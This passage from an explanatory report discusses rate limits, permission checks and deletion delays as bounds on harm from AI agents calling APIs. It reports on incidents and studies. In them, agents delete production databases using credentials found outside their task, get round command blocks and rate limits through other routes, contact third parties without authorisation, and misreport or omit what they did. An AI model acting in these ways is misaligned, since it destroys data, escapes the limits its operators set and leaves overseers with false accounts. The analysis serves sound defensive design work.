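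The researchers ran this search deliberately, with ordinary scripts, so it doesn't show how often an agent would do the same. The arithmetic still applies, since an agent with access to a search or export tool sends the same kinds of request. If an agent mistakenly copies private data somewhere public, stopping it prevents further copying but doesn't bring back what has already leaked. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that about half of the phone numbers in a Facebook dataset that leaked in 2021 were still active on WhatsApp. The limit caps how many records can get out before someone stops the agent, but each record may go on causing harm for years.

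### Loops that never reach the limit

The virus throttle detects slow worms late or not at all. Each second, its queue grows by the number of new connections the worm attempts, minus the one that the throttle releases. A worm that attempts two a second would take about 100 seconds to fill the queue and would make about 100 connections in that time. A worm that attempts one a second would never fill the queue and could continue indefinitely.

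An agent that stays below its rate limit never receives a 429 error, so an alert triggered by refused requests won't go off. Zuplo's *API Cost Protection*, a guide from a company that sells API management software, points out that a client making 99 requests a minute under a limit of 100 can make 142,560 in a day.

Many faulty loops are slow because the harness waits for a reply before it tries again. Suppose a service takes longer than 30 seconds to process a document, and the harness gives up after 30 seconds and resends the request. The harness then sends two requests a minute, so a limit of 60 a minute would not affect it, and the service may complete and charge for every request.

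The best-known story about such a loop comes from *The $1.6 Million Weekend* (2026), an article in the software trade magazine SD Times. An unnamed enterprise opens its contract review service, which costs $1.58 per document, to AI agents. On Friday evening, an agent hits a timeout and starts retrying. By Monday morning, it has processed the same document a thousand times. The article multiplies this across a batch of a thousand contracts to reach a bill of $1.6 million. According to the article, all the requests were within the rate limits.

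The story is almost certainly an illustration. The article gives no company, date, invoice or witness, and its total comes from multiplying round numbers. apidays, which runs an API newsletter, credits the story to Derric Gilling and calls it an "example". Gilling is WSO2's vice president responsible for API management and chief executive of its subsidiary Moesif, which specialises in API analytics and monetization, according to WSO2's *Derric Gilling*. The article also argues for more capable API gateways, so its author has a commercial interest in the problem.

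Zuplo nevertheless retells it as a real incident that "happened in early 2026" and credits SD Times with reporting it. Its opening version also leaves out the thousand contracts and has one agent retry a $1.58 call "over a thousand times" and run up $1.6 million, although a thousand such calls would cost $1,580.

By the original's figures, the loop isn't slow either. If the weekend lasts 62 hours, from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning, a million requests is about 269 a minute. Under a limit of 60 a minute, with a bucket of 60, the agent could make at most 223,260 requests, which would cost about $353,000. The limit would have prevented more than three quarters of the bill. The article's claim that a slow retry loop "passes every rate limit" fits the single document much better, because a thousand retries in 62 hours is one every 3.7 minutes, which hardly any limit would prevent.

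Zuplo also describes a better-sourced case, which it credits to The Register, a technology news site. In February 2026 someone stole a Google Gemini API key from a three-person startup in Mexico and ran up a bill of $82,314 in 48 hours. The startup usually spent about $180 a month. The thief sent automated requests at high speed, unlike the slow loop in the other story, but in both cases the cost built up from requests that each looked valid.

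Catching a loop that stays under the limit requires checking what its requests contain or cost. The SD Times article suggests that gateways track each agent session, and gives the example of 127 identical requests that have cost $200, at $3.21 a minute. That is about two requests a minute, so a rate limit low enough to stop the loop would make the service nearly useless for ordinary work. A check for identical requests could stop the loop after about an hour, whereas letting it run until Monday morning would cost about $11,900.

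## When is one permitted call enough to do the damage?

The wrong emails and the retry loop did serious harm only after hundreds or thousands of requests. In April 2026, an AI agent used a single request to delete a company's production database, the live one its customers relied on.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

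To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like an API key. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway one request with the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume that held the production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

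Railway's own description of the incident agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest access Railway offers. The API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services by hand, already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

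When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits what happened, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest one he could still find was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but doesn't say which copy it used to recover the data.

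The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though reports disagree about the date. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon and describes 23 April as the day before. An article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The mistake may come from Crane's post, which begins "Yesterday afternoon" and is dated 25 April in LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026).

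The length of the outage is less clear. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's figure of "30+ hours" is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By the time he published the post, he had restored the three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. On the Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

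The full recovery took two days, according to Computing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's announcement, dated 27 April, that Railway had recovered the data.

### When the safe number of calls is zero

Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit or cooldown for destructive operations. Railway did have a general limit, which its *Public API Reference* gave in 2025 as 1,000 requests an hour, but the deletion used only one request. Railway's *Public API* now lists limits of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 requests an hour, depending on the customer's plan.

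Even a limit of one request a day would have allowed the deletion, unless the agent had already used that day's request, perhaps to look up the volume's ID. A daily or lifetime limit of one deletion would certainly have allowed it.

An operator can work out how many calls are safe by dividing the harm they are willing to accept by the most harm one call can do, and rounding down. The firm that would accept 500 wrong emails can allow 500 calls if each reaches one customer, and five if each reaches 100. If one call can reach all 2,000 customers, the firm can't safely allow any. The harm bound gives the same result, because any limit that permits calls permits at least one, and a shorter stopping time can't reduce that below one.

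A cap of zero calls is a permission check rather than a rate limit, because the service doesn't have to count calls over a time window. It only has to check whether the key is allowed to perform the operation.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a permission was available. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the API. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but accepts that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Railway's documentation lists tokens that cover a single workspace or a single environment within a project. A token for staging alone should not have worked on production. But none of these tokens is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If Crane had made a production token to manage domains, an agent that found it could apparently still have deleted the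 production volume.

Someone at the company still needs to be able to delete volumes. Crane wants destructive calls to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. Typing the name would do little to stop an agent that can look it up. Approval through a channel the agent can't use would work better, because the agent then couldn't delete any volumes by itself.

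### Calls that do more than their count suggests

Railway wasn't unusual in offering a call like this. Akamai's *Delete a volume* documents a similar operation at another cloud provider, with a warning that customers cannot undo it. Other calls also have effects out of proportion to their number, for several different reasons:

- A cascading delete removes things the request doesn't mention. The call in AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* deletes a database and all its automated backups, though snapshots that the customer made manually survive.
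- A bulk endpoint accepts a list of things to change. Langfuse, a service that stores records of what language model applications do, lets one request delete many of these records. It advises customers not to send more than 30 to 50 at a time.
- A query-based change applies to everything that matches a description. The search engine Elasticsearch has a "delete by query" operation, and a query that matches every document deletes them all.
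- A change to configuration or access rights can remove the protection against another action. AWS lets customers block the deletion of a database, but AWS also documents a call, `modify-db-instance`, that turns this protection off.
- A transfer of money has an amount attached. The payment company Stripe has a "create a transfer" operation, which is one request whether it moves $10 or $100,000.
- A call can publish secrets. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has an "update a repository" operation that can make a private project public, including any passwords left in its files.

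A service could limit the number of records in a bulk request or the amount of money in a transfer. A request for a cascading or query-based deletion doesn't show how much it will delete, so the service would have to work that out before running it. Making a project public has no obvious unit to limit, because one project might contain nothing sensitive while another contains credentials for the company's bank account.

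An agent that may both change a database's settings and delete databases can get past deletion protection with two calls, one to switch the protection off and one to delete the database. The first call is easy to underrate because it does no damage by itself, and AWS notes that it doesn't cause an outage. An operator who wants no databases deleted also has to withhold permission to change the protection setting, or require human approval for that change.

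### One command that makes many calls

Two months before the PocketOS incident, an agent destroyed another company's infrastructure with a command that issued many API calls. Fortune (2026) reported the case in March. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a new website to AWS when the agent deleted the infrastructure of the community's existing course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

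The command was `terraform destroy`. Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, from a written description. It keeps a "state file" listing the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes those resources.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) traces the accident to a new computer. On the evening of 26 February he started work without the Terraform state file, which was still on his old machine. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating everything again. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and told Claude about it. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.

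Claude then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The course site went down, and when he opened the AWS console, the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers were gone.

The automated backups had also disappeared. AWS's documentation says customers can't recover them after deleting a database, but AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. About 24 hours after the deletion, they restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

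Terraform makes separate API calls for the resources it deletes, so a limit on delete calls might have given him time to intervene. Where the operator puts the limit matters, because a limit in the harness on how many commands Claude Code could run would have counted `terraform destroy` as one command.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that Terraform was going to create about a hundred resources when it started without the state file. If the production system was about that size, and AWS had allowed one deletion a minute, removing everything would have taken more than an hour and a half. Grigorev was half-watching the site and noticed when it stopped loading, so at that rate he could probably have stopped Terraform with most of the system still in place.

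The database might still have been lost. *Destroy infrastructure*, from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, shows that the tool deletes what is inside a network before the network itself, and Grigorev's database was inside one. Terraform also works on up to ten resources at once by default, according to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*. The database could therefore have been among the first resources deleted. AWS says nobody can cancel a database's deletion once it has begun. To save it, Grigorev would have needed another part of the site to fail first, and would have had to react before the database's turn came.

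Grigorev rebuilt most of the other resources fairly quickly with Terraform while he waited for AWS. Nearly all the lasting harm would have come from one deletion out of about a hundred, so a limit that prevented the others would mainly have spared him some rebuilding.

A cap of zero on deleting the database would have been more dependable. AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases created in its console, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform. He turned the protection on afterwards, in both AWS and Terraform. He points out that someone can still disable it from the command line, so it adds a step to deletion but doesn't prevent it.

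Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. The agent had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also seen the destructive command before it ran. His approval didn't prevent the damage because he misunderstood what the command would delete. He now reviews Terraform's plan, which lists the resources it will change, and runs the commands himself.

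He is also sceptical of blocking particular commands. He told Rootly about a post describing an agent that wasn't allowed to use `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files, and wrote a Python script to delete them instead. The anecdote is secondhand, but a filter in the harness does block only one way of deleting something, and an agent that can write code may find another. If the service refuses deletions from the agent's key, it doesn't matter which program sends the request.

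### Delaying the deletion

After the PocketOS incident, Railway made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in the dashboard. When a customer, sungkhum, asked about the problem on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed the change. Railway also began delaying backup deletions.

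Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another user had run into the same difference between the dashboard and the API. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes using `volumeDelete` to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", but that doesn't help if an agent doesn't read it.

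Delaying deletions postpones the effect of every call, including the first, which a rate limit would let through immediately. Suppose an agent deletes volumes for t hours before someone notices and restores everything they can. With a 48-hour delay, only deletions requested more than 48 hours earlier are permanent. If t is less than 48, the agent hasn't permanently deleted anything, however many calls it made. If t is longer, the harm bound applies with t − 48 in place of t.

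Crane would have been well within the window, since he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A company that loses a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on Friday and notices at 9 a.m. on Monday would be too late, because 64 hours would have passed. The delay also doesn't prevent an outage. If an agent deletes the volume a website depends on, the site may be down until someone restores it.

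The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, or it could undo the protection with one more call. Railway's delay seems to meet this requirement. In August 2026, alfer-svg (2026) complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that a volume remained after attempts to delete it through the API, the command line and the dashboard's own agent. Railway's automated support replied that one of the attempts had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period, which nobody could shorten.

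In the same exchange, the API had returned "true" to indicate success, but the volume was still on the list. An agent that checks its work could conclude that the deletion had failed and try something more drastic. Services can reduce this risk by clearly marking the volume as scheduled for deletion.

The delay also covers only the operations the provider includes. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026), who had accidentally replaced a production volume in May, was told in a reply that the 48-hour window applied if the original had been deleted, but not if it had been wiped. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent with the database's own password could also delete every record inside the volume without calling `volumeDelete`. Volume backups help with such deletions, but Railway tells customers that they don't protect against deleting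 the volume itself and recommends separate exports of the data for that. After his accident, Grigorev also started keeping copies outside both the database and Terraform's control.

Some actions can't be reversed once they take effect. A company can hold outgoing emails for an hour and cancel the wrong ones, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. An hour's delay is fine for a refund notice but less so for a password reset that someone is waiting for. A bank transfer can also be held, and may be very hard to recover after the recipient has withdrawn the money.

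Reading data is harder to delay, because an agent usually needs the answer before it can continue. In Railway's next major incident, the harm was disclosure. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an attacker broke into Railway's systems on 20 October and decrypted stored customer settings from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. They believe the attacker was looking for AI service keys that could be sold.

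About 26 hours passed between the first successful exploit and the attacker's removal. If the attacker had only deleted volumes through the normal API, the 48-hour delay would have left time to restore them all. But the delay couldn't protect secrets the attacker had already stolen, so Railway replaced its internal credentials and cancelled every user session and token to stop stolen copies from working. Customers can likewise replace a leaked key to an AI service, although the thief may use it first. Replacing keys doesn't help when the leaked data is a customer's name, address or medical history.

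## What do agents do when they hit a limit?

When a service refuses a request, its records don't change, but the agent's task is still unfinished. What the agent does next depends on the model, the harness, and the libraries the harness uses to send requests. The refusal may never reach the model, because ordinary software often waits and resends the request until the service accepts it.

### Waiting and trying again

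Clients usually retry failed requests with exponential backoff. They wait one second before trying again, then two, then four, doubling the wait each time. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that spacing out retries protects an overloaded server. Doubling soon produces very long waits, so most clients cap them. Amazon usually limits the number of attempts too, because clients would otherwise keep retrying at the maximum wait.

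Backoff reduces the load on the server, but it hardly reduces how much an agent gets done. Suppose a script that deletes contacts faces a fixed-window limit of 60 requests a minute. It uses up the allowance in the first second, gets a 429, and waits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds between retries. The last retry goes out 64 seconds after the start, four seconds into the next minute, and succeeds. The script then uses the rest of that minute's allowance in about a second and starts waiting again. It still deletes 60 contacts every minute, with a handful of refused requests in between.

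Clients that share a limit may all wait for the same moment to retry. Suppose 30 agents use up a shared per-minute allowance in 20 seconds. If the service reports the time remaining, all 30 wait 40 seconds and retry at once. Amazon's remedy is jitter, which makes each wait partly random. This spreads out the retries but doesn't change how many actions the agents complete. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, warns that without jitter a brief network fault can set off waves of retries that amplify themselves. In 2023, Brooker added a note to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015) that most AWS software development kits (SDKs, the libraries that customers use to call its services) now support both jitter and exponential backoff, which lengthens the wait after each failed attempt.

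A retry budget limits how many retries a client may make in total. Google gives the example of 60 retries a minute for a whole process, which stops retrying failed requests once it reaches that limit. Amazon uses a token bucket, and added one to the AWS SDK in 2016. Both methods count only retries, so they wouldn't stop an agent from wrongly deleting 10,000 different contacts, because each deletion is a first attempt. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, only the SDK's "adaptive" mode can delay a first request. AWS recommends the standard mode by default and the adaptive mode for narrower cases, such as workloads that are throttled often and can tolerate delays.

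How long a harness keeps retrying determines which rate-limit errors reach the model. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tests how well models research company accounts. Its harness returns an error to the model when the model calls a tool with the wrong inputs, but when a tool's service reports a rate limit, the harness retries the request itself, up to eight times with backoff and jitter. If the first wait were one second and each wait doubled, eight retries would cover 255 seconds. A limit that resets every minute would reset at least four times in that period, so the error would rarely reach the model. A daily quota would usually outlast the retries.

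A per-minute limit on such a harness therefore mostly delays actions. The model gets no chance to reconsider the task, and the person who assigned it may notice only that it took longer.

### Three attempts at three layers

Several pieces of software may independently retry the same request. AWS says every client in one of its SDKs automatically retries errors that look temporary, including throttling. The harness may also have its own retry rule, and the model may call the tool again when the harness reports a failure.

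One intended action can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests if the model makes three tool calls, the harness tries each call three times, and the SDK sends three requests for each try. Google's example has four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64 requests, and Amazon's has three attempts at each of five layers, which makes 243. Both companies recommend against retrying at several layers, and Amazon's usual practice is to retry at a single point. An operator can set the number of attempts in the SDK and the harness. The model has no such setting, but the operator can ask it in the prompt not to retry, or have the harness refuse repeated calls.

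If the service refuses all 27 requests, they only add traffic. The danger comes from requests that succeed but appear to have failed.

### The same refund, 27 times

Suppose an agent refunds a customer $50. The payment service makes the refund, but its reply takes longer than 30 seconds, so the SDK times out. Amazon points out that a timeout doesn't show whether the action took place. If the SDK resends the request, the customer gets another $50. If all 27 attempts end the same way, the customer gets $1,350 in total. Like the slow loops described earlier, these requests stay far below a limit of 60 a minute.

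A request that gets a 429 is normally safe to retry because the service has refused to carry it out. After a timeout, the client can't tell whether the request was carried out. The sample code in AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* retries after either a 429 or a "gateway timeout", which means an intermediate server gave up waiting for a reply. The code resends a POST request, the type that often creates something new, so whether a retry is safe after a timeout depends on how the receiving service handles repeats.

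Some actions are naturally safe to repeat. Deleting contact number 51 twice removes one contact, though running "delete the oldest contact" twice removes two. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Amazon generally considers operations with side effects unsafe to retry unless they are idempotent, and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* likewise recommends adding retries for idempotent services.

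A service can make an action safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique code that the client attaches to a request. When a refund request first arrives, the service makes the refund and stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. Amazon gives the example of its request to start virtual machines on its cloud, which accepts a key so that a retry doesn't start and charge for a second set.

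When an agent retries a refund, the number of refunds the customer receives depends on which layer creates the idempotency key. If the SDK creates a key for each request the harness gives it, the SDK's own three retries share a key, but the harness's next try gets a new one, and the customer receives nine refunds. If the harness creates one key per tool call, the customer receives three, because the model made three calls. To issue only one refund, the harness has to tie the key to the intended action, such as "refund for order 4471", and reuse it when the model asks for the same action again.

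The key protects against repeating the refund but not against refunding the wrong customer. It also doesn't reduce the number of requests, so all 27 may still count towards the rate limit.

### When the model reads the refusal

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how models respond to a failed tool call. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a collection of tests in which models operate simulated services. They replayed each task up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and let the model continue. In 24 of their 168 scenarios, the failure was a rate limit.

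Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, three times on each scenario, for 360 runs per error message. The models could only call the tools in the task and had no terminal, browser or clock. A task counted as recovered if the services ended up in the state that the correct sequence of calls would have produced.

| Error message after the rate limit | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
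| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause only | 5% |
| The cause, then "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause, then an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |
| The cause, then an instruction to call an unhelpful tool | 66% |
| The cause, then an instruction the agent couldn't follow | 8% |

When agents received the message "Wait before retrying," which is wording from GitHub's MCP server, they ended their turn without completing the task in 94% of runs and made an average of 0.37 further tool calls. All five models had similar results, with recovery between 1% and 11%. When the message named the call to repeat, recovery ranged from 78% to 99%.

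The agents were more persistent when the error message contained less information. When it was only "Operation failed.", which gives no hint of a limit, they completed the task in most runs. They nearly always stopped once the message gave the cause, which Xu and Wu note is consistent with how web standards treat a 429. Even an instruction to call the wrong tool led to 66% recovery, because it prompted the agents to keep going and they repeated the failed call along the way.

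The test didn't enforce a wait, and the same call succeeded as soon as an agent repeated it. Under a real limit of 60 calls a minute, an agent that retried immediately might have received another 429. The experiment shows how agents respond to one refusal, but not whether they would give up after five.

Xu and Wu treat stopping as a failure, which makes sense for their purpose and for a customer whose order didn't go through. But if the agent had been deleting the wrong contacts, the 94% that stopped would be the good outcome, and the message that raised recovery to 88% would have led the agent to resume deleting them. The agent can't tell from the error message which situation it is in, because a service sends the same 429 for right and wrong deletions.

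Vague wording is common in practice. Xu and Wu also examined 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Thirty of the rate-limit messages suggested a next step, and 20 of those said to wait and retry. None named the call to repeat. An agent that can only call tools would often get the kind of message after which the tested models stopped. But an operator can't count on the agent stopping if the server's developer may later rewrite the message to make agents more reliable.

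Other agents respond to a limit by changing the task. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers from Amazon and three universities, studies how models cope with awkward APIs. In one example, a user asks an agent to text the last person who messaged them. The agent requests the full message history and is told that retrieval is temporarily limited to recent messages. Asking for fewer messages would have worked, but the agent instead texts the first person in the user's contacts and reports success.

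The models in that study date from 2025 and earlier, so the error rates may be out of date. The example still shows how a seemingly harmless limit on reading can lead to a wrong action through another call the limit doesn't cover.

### Agents with more ways to continue

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University gave agents many more options. The agents ran in isolated test environments with access to the web and, on several harnesses, a full command line. The team gave them ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated errors that got in the way, with no attacker or malicious instruction involved. The paper defines an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error.

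Across five harnesses and seven kinds of error, 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The rate was highest in the rate-limit scenario, where a user asks the agent to analyse data at a web address and the server returns a 429. Of the 180 runs of that scenario, 91.7% contained unsafe behaviour. The lowest rate was 10.6%, for a script that needed missing software.

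The table shows GPT-5's most common behaviours in the rate-limit scenario on four harnesses, with 18 runs on each. One run can appear in several rows.

| Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access circumvention | 11 | 2 | 17 | 14 |
| Web reconnaissance | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakening the security of a connection | 13 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Contacting third parties, or preparing to | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
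| False or unsupported claims | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

The most relevant row is remote access circumvention, in which an agent tries to evade a rate limit or another defence of a remote service. It appears in 44 of the 72 runs. The category includes repeated retries after a 429, though not a single ordinary retry, so the count doesn't mean that most of the agents got past a limit. The grading rules have no "low" severity for this category, so every case enters the headline figure as medium or high.

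The 17 runs on HAL could therefore include some agents that mainly kept retrying and others that tried a route the server hadn't offered. Jha and colleagues don't give separate numbers for the two. The difference matters to an operator because retries are still subject to the limit, while another route may avoid it. The category also includes failed attempts. Across all seven scenarios, 58% to 85% of GPT-5's attempted unsafe behaviours succeeded, depending on the harness.

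A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the behaviours. Jha and colleagues compared its grades with those of human experts on 260 behaviours, and the two agreed on the category 96.5% of the time and on the severity 89.2% of the time. They also had the model grade 406 successful runs without errors, where it rated two behaviours as low severity, one as medium and none as high.

That comparison is good evidence that the grader doesn't mistake ordinary work for a meltdown. It says less about the circumvention figures, because a run without errors contains no refusals to retry. A grader that was too strict about persistence would have had nothing to flag. Even so, the other rows are hard to explain as strict grading of retries. In 22 of the 72 rate-limit runs, the agent contacted someone without authorisation or took steps towards doing so, because it couldn't read a file. (The email tool only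 simulated sending.)

The harness made a big difference to how agents responded. With Codex, GPT-5 rarely tried to get round the limit, but it made false or unsupported claims in 14 of 18 runs. These runs took about 60% fewer steps than error-free runs of the same task. On the other three harnesses, runs with meltdowns in the rate-limit scenario took 2.7 to 6.1 times as many steps as error-free ones. Plausibly, Codex tended to finish early with a poor answer while the others kept looking. The limit reduced what the agents got from one server, but in most of these cases it increased their total steps.

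A smaller pilot tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on four of the seven errors, including the 429. Medium- or high-severity behaviours appeared in 53 of 80 runs. The overall total includes these runs, but the paper's text doesn't give a separate rate for the 429. Half the runs used a mode that instructs the agent to persist until it reaches a goal. Those runs contained 52 unsafe behaviours, compared with 39 in the normal runs. The sample is small, but the direction is unsurprising, because the agent is still under instruction to persist when a service blocks its requests.

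Circumvention increased with each successive model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and with model size within the GPT-5.4 family. Jha and colleagues caution that they ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. We can't tell from these results whether the trend continued in the newer models OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

Agents' reports are unreliable accounts of what happened. Across the study, the agents' final messages to the user omitted about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. An operator who reads only the final message may not learn that the agent hit a limit or what it did afterwards. The logs of the service that set the limit would include the refused requests, but not what the agent did on other sites.

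### Why one group of agents stopped and the other carried on

Xu and Wu's agents gave up in 94% of runs after being told to wait, whereas more than 90% of Jha and colleagues' rate-limit runs contained unsafe behaviour. These results can both be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

The agents' tools are probably the most important difference between the two studies. When a service refuses an order, an agent that can only place and cancel orders can do little more than repeat the call or end its turn, and without a clock it can't time a wait. An agent with a browser and a command line can wait, search elsewhere, write a script or contact someone. Xu and Wu found that agents almost never persisted when told only the cause of the failure. A standard 429 error gives much the same information, so the wording alone seems unlikely to explain why GPT-5 carried on in the other study.

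Wording still matters within a given set of tools, as the jump from 6% to 88% shows. The harness also matters. With the same task and the same error, the number of GPT-5 runs with circumvention rose from 2 on Codex to 17 on HAL. The harnesses differ in their instructions to the model, tools and rules for ending a run, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause either.

The two teams also graded persistence in opposite ways. Xu and Wu's test rewarded an agent for calling again after a refusal, because the second call completed the task. Under the rules in *Agent Meltdowns*, an agent that keeps calling after repeated 429s can count as circumventing a limit. Bigeard and colleagues set their harness to retry up to eight times as routine error handling. Whether retrying is good engineering or evasion depends partly on whether the client waits as long as the service specifies, which the rates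 in these studies don't measure.

The two studies have no models in common. Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.5 and later models, while the Cornell team's OpenAI models went no later than GPT-5.4. Newer models might be more willing to stop, but they could also behave quite differently with a browser and a command line than with a few order tools. Running Xu and Wu's models on the Cornell team's rate-limit scenario would help settle this.

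### Ending, postponing or moving the work

If the contact-list agent ends its turn when a rate limit stops it after 50 deletions, the damage stays at 50 until someone tells it to continue. That person may well do so, because "I hit a rate limit" sounds like a technical delay and gives them no reason to check the deleted contacts. The limit is more useful if the harness also lists those contacts and prompts that person to confirm they were the right ones to delete.

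Stopping halfway through a change can also do harm. Suppose an agent moves 50 bookings to a new calendar by deleting them all from the old one and then creating them in the new one. With an allowance of 60 requests and no retries, it deletes 50, creates 10 and stops. Forty bookings are now missing, although every request was correct and the limit worked as designed. Creating the new bookings first would have left duplicates, which are much easier to fix.

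If the harness waits and retries, the refusal only delays the deletions, and the earlier bound on harm still applies. Suspending the agent after many refusals, as the virus throttle cut off infected computers, would prevent the remaining deletions.

The bound fails if the agent moves to a route that the limit doesn't cover. Suppose the API allows 60 contact deletions a minute, but the agent can also log in to the service's website and upload a file that replaces the whole contact list. Once the API starts refusing requests, the agent may see the upload as an efficient way to finish. The limit doesn't bound the total harm, because it restricts only the harm done through the API. Here the refusal would make things worse, because it would push the agent from deleting one contact per request to uploading a file that can remove all of them.

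A limit on the agent's total steps covers more routes than a limit at one service, since it applies wherever the agent goes. Jha and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the harness had ended every run after a fixed number of steps:

| Run ends after | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 steps | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 steps | 20.0% | 10.6% |
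| 20 steps | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A cap tight enough to prevent half of the meltdowns would have ruined more than a third of the successful runs, and one loose enough to spare most ordinary work would have prevented few meltdowns. The tasks were short, so the exact thresholds wouldn't carry over to longer ones. The trade-off would probably still be poor, because an agent can do something unsafe in its first few steps and useful work often takes more.

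Closing the other routes is more direct. The operator of the contact-list agent could give it no website login, restrict its network access to the API, and withhold permission for bulk uploads. The operator would also need to check the harness, since some harnesses are set up to switch to another account when a service throttles the first. With only one way left to delete contacts, a refusal can still end or postpone the work, but the agent can't finish it through a route the limit doesn't cover.

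## What happens when parallel instances or several keys share the work?

An agent with only one way to delete contacts may still have several allowances for doing it. Companies often run many copies, or instances, of an agent at once, and how much they can do together depends on which requests the limit counts together.

Suppose 20 instances email customers through a service that allows 60 requests a minute, with a burst capacity of 60. If the service counts their requests together, the instances can send at most b + rT messages in total, the same as one agent, which is 2,160 over 35 minutes. If the service counts each instance's requests separately, they can send up to 20 × (b + rT), or 43,200.

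The general rule is to add up b + rT for every counter the work can reach. More agents or more keys raise the total only if they bring more counters. The table gives the 35-minute ceiling for some common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Counted per key | Counted per organisation | Counted per IP address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 instances, one key, one address | 2,160 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 20 instances, one key, 20 addresses | 2,160 | 2,160 | 43,200 |
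| 20 instances, 20 keys, one address | 43,200 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| One agent, 20 keys, one address | 43,200 | 2,160 | 2,160 |

Extra counters can cancel a limit's protection. A single agent under this limit needs more than half an hour to email all 2,000 of the firm's customers. Twenty instances with separate counters can send 1,200 messages at once and another 1,200 a minute. If they divide the list, they finish in 40 seconds, as quickly as the single agent did without a limit.

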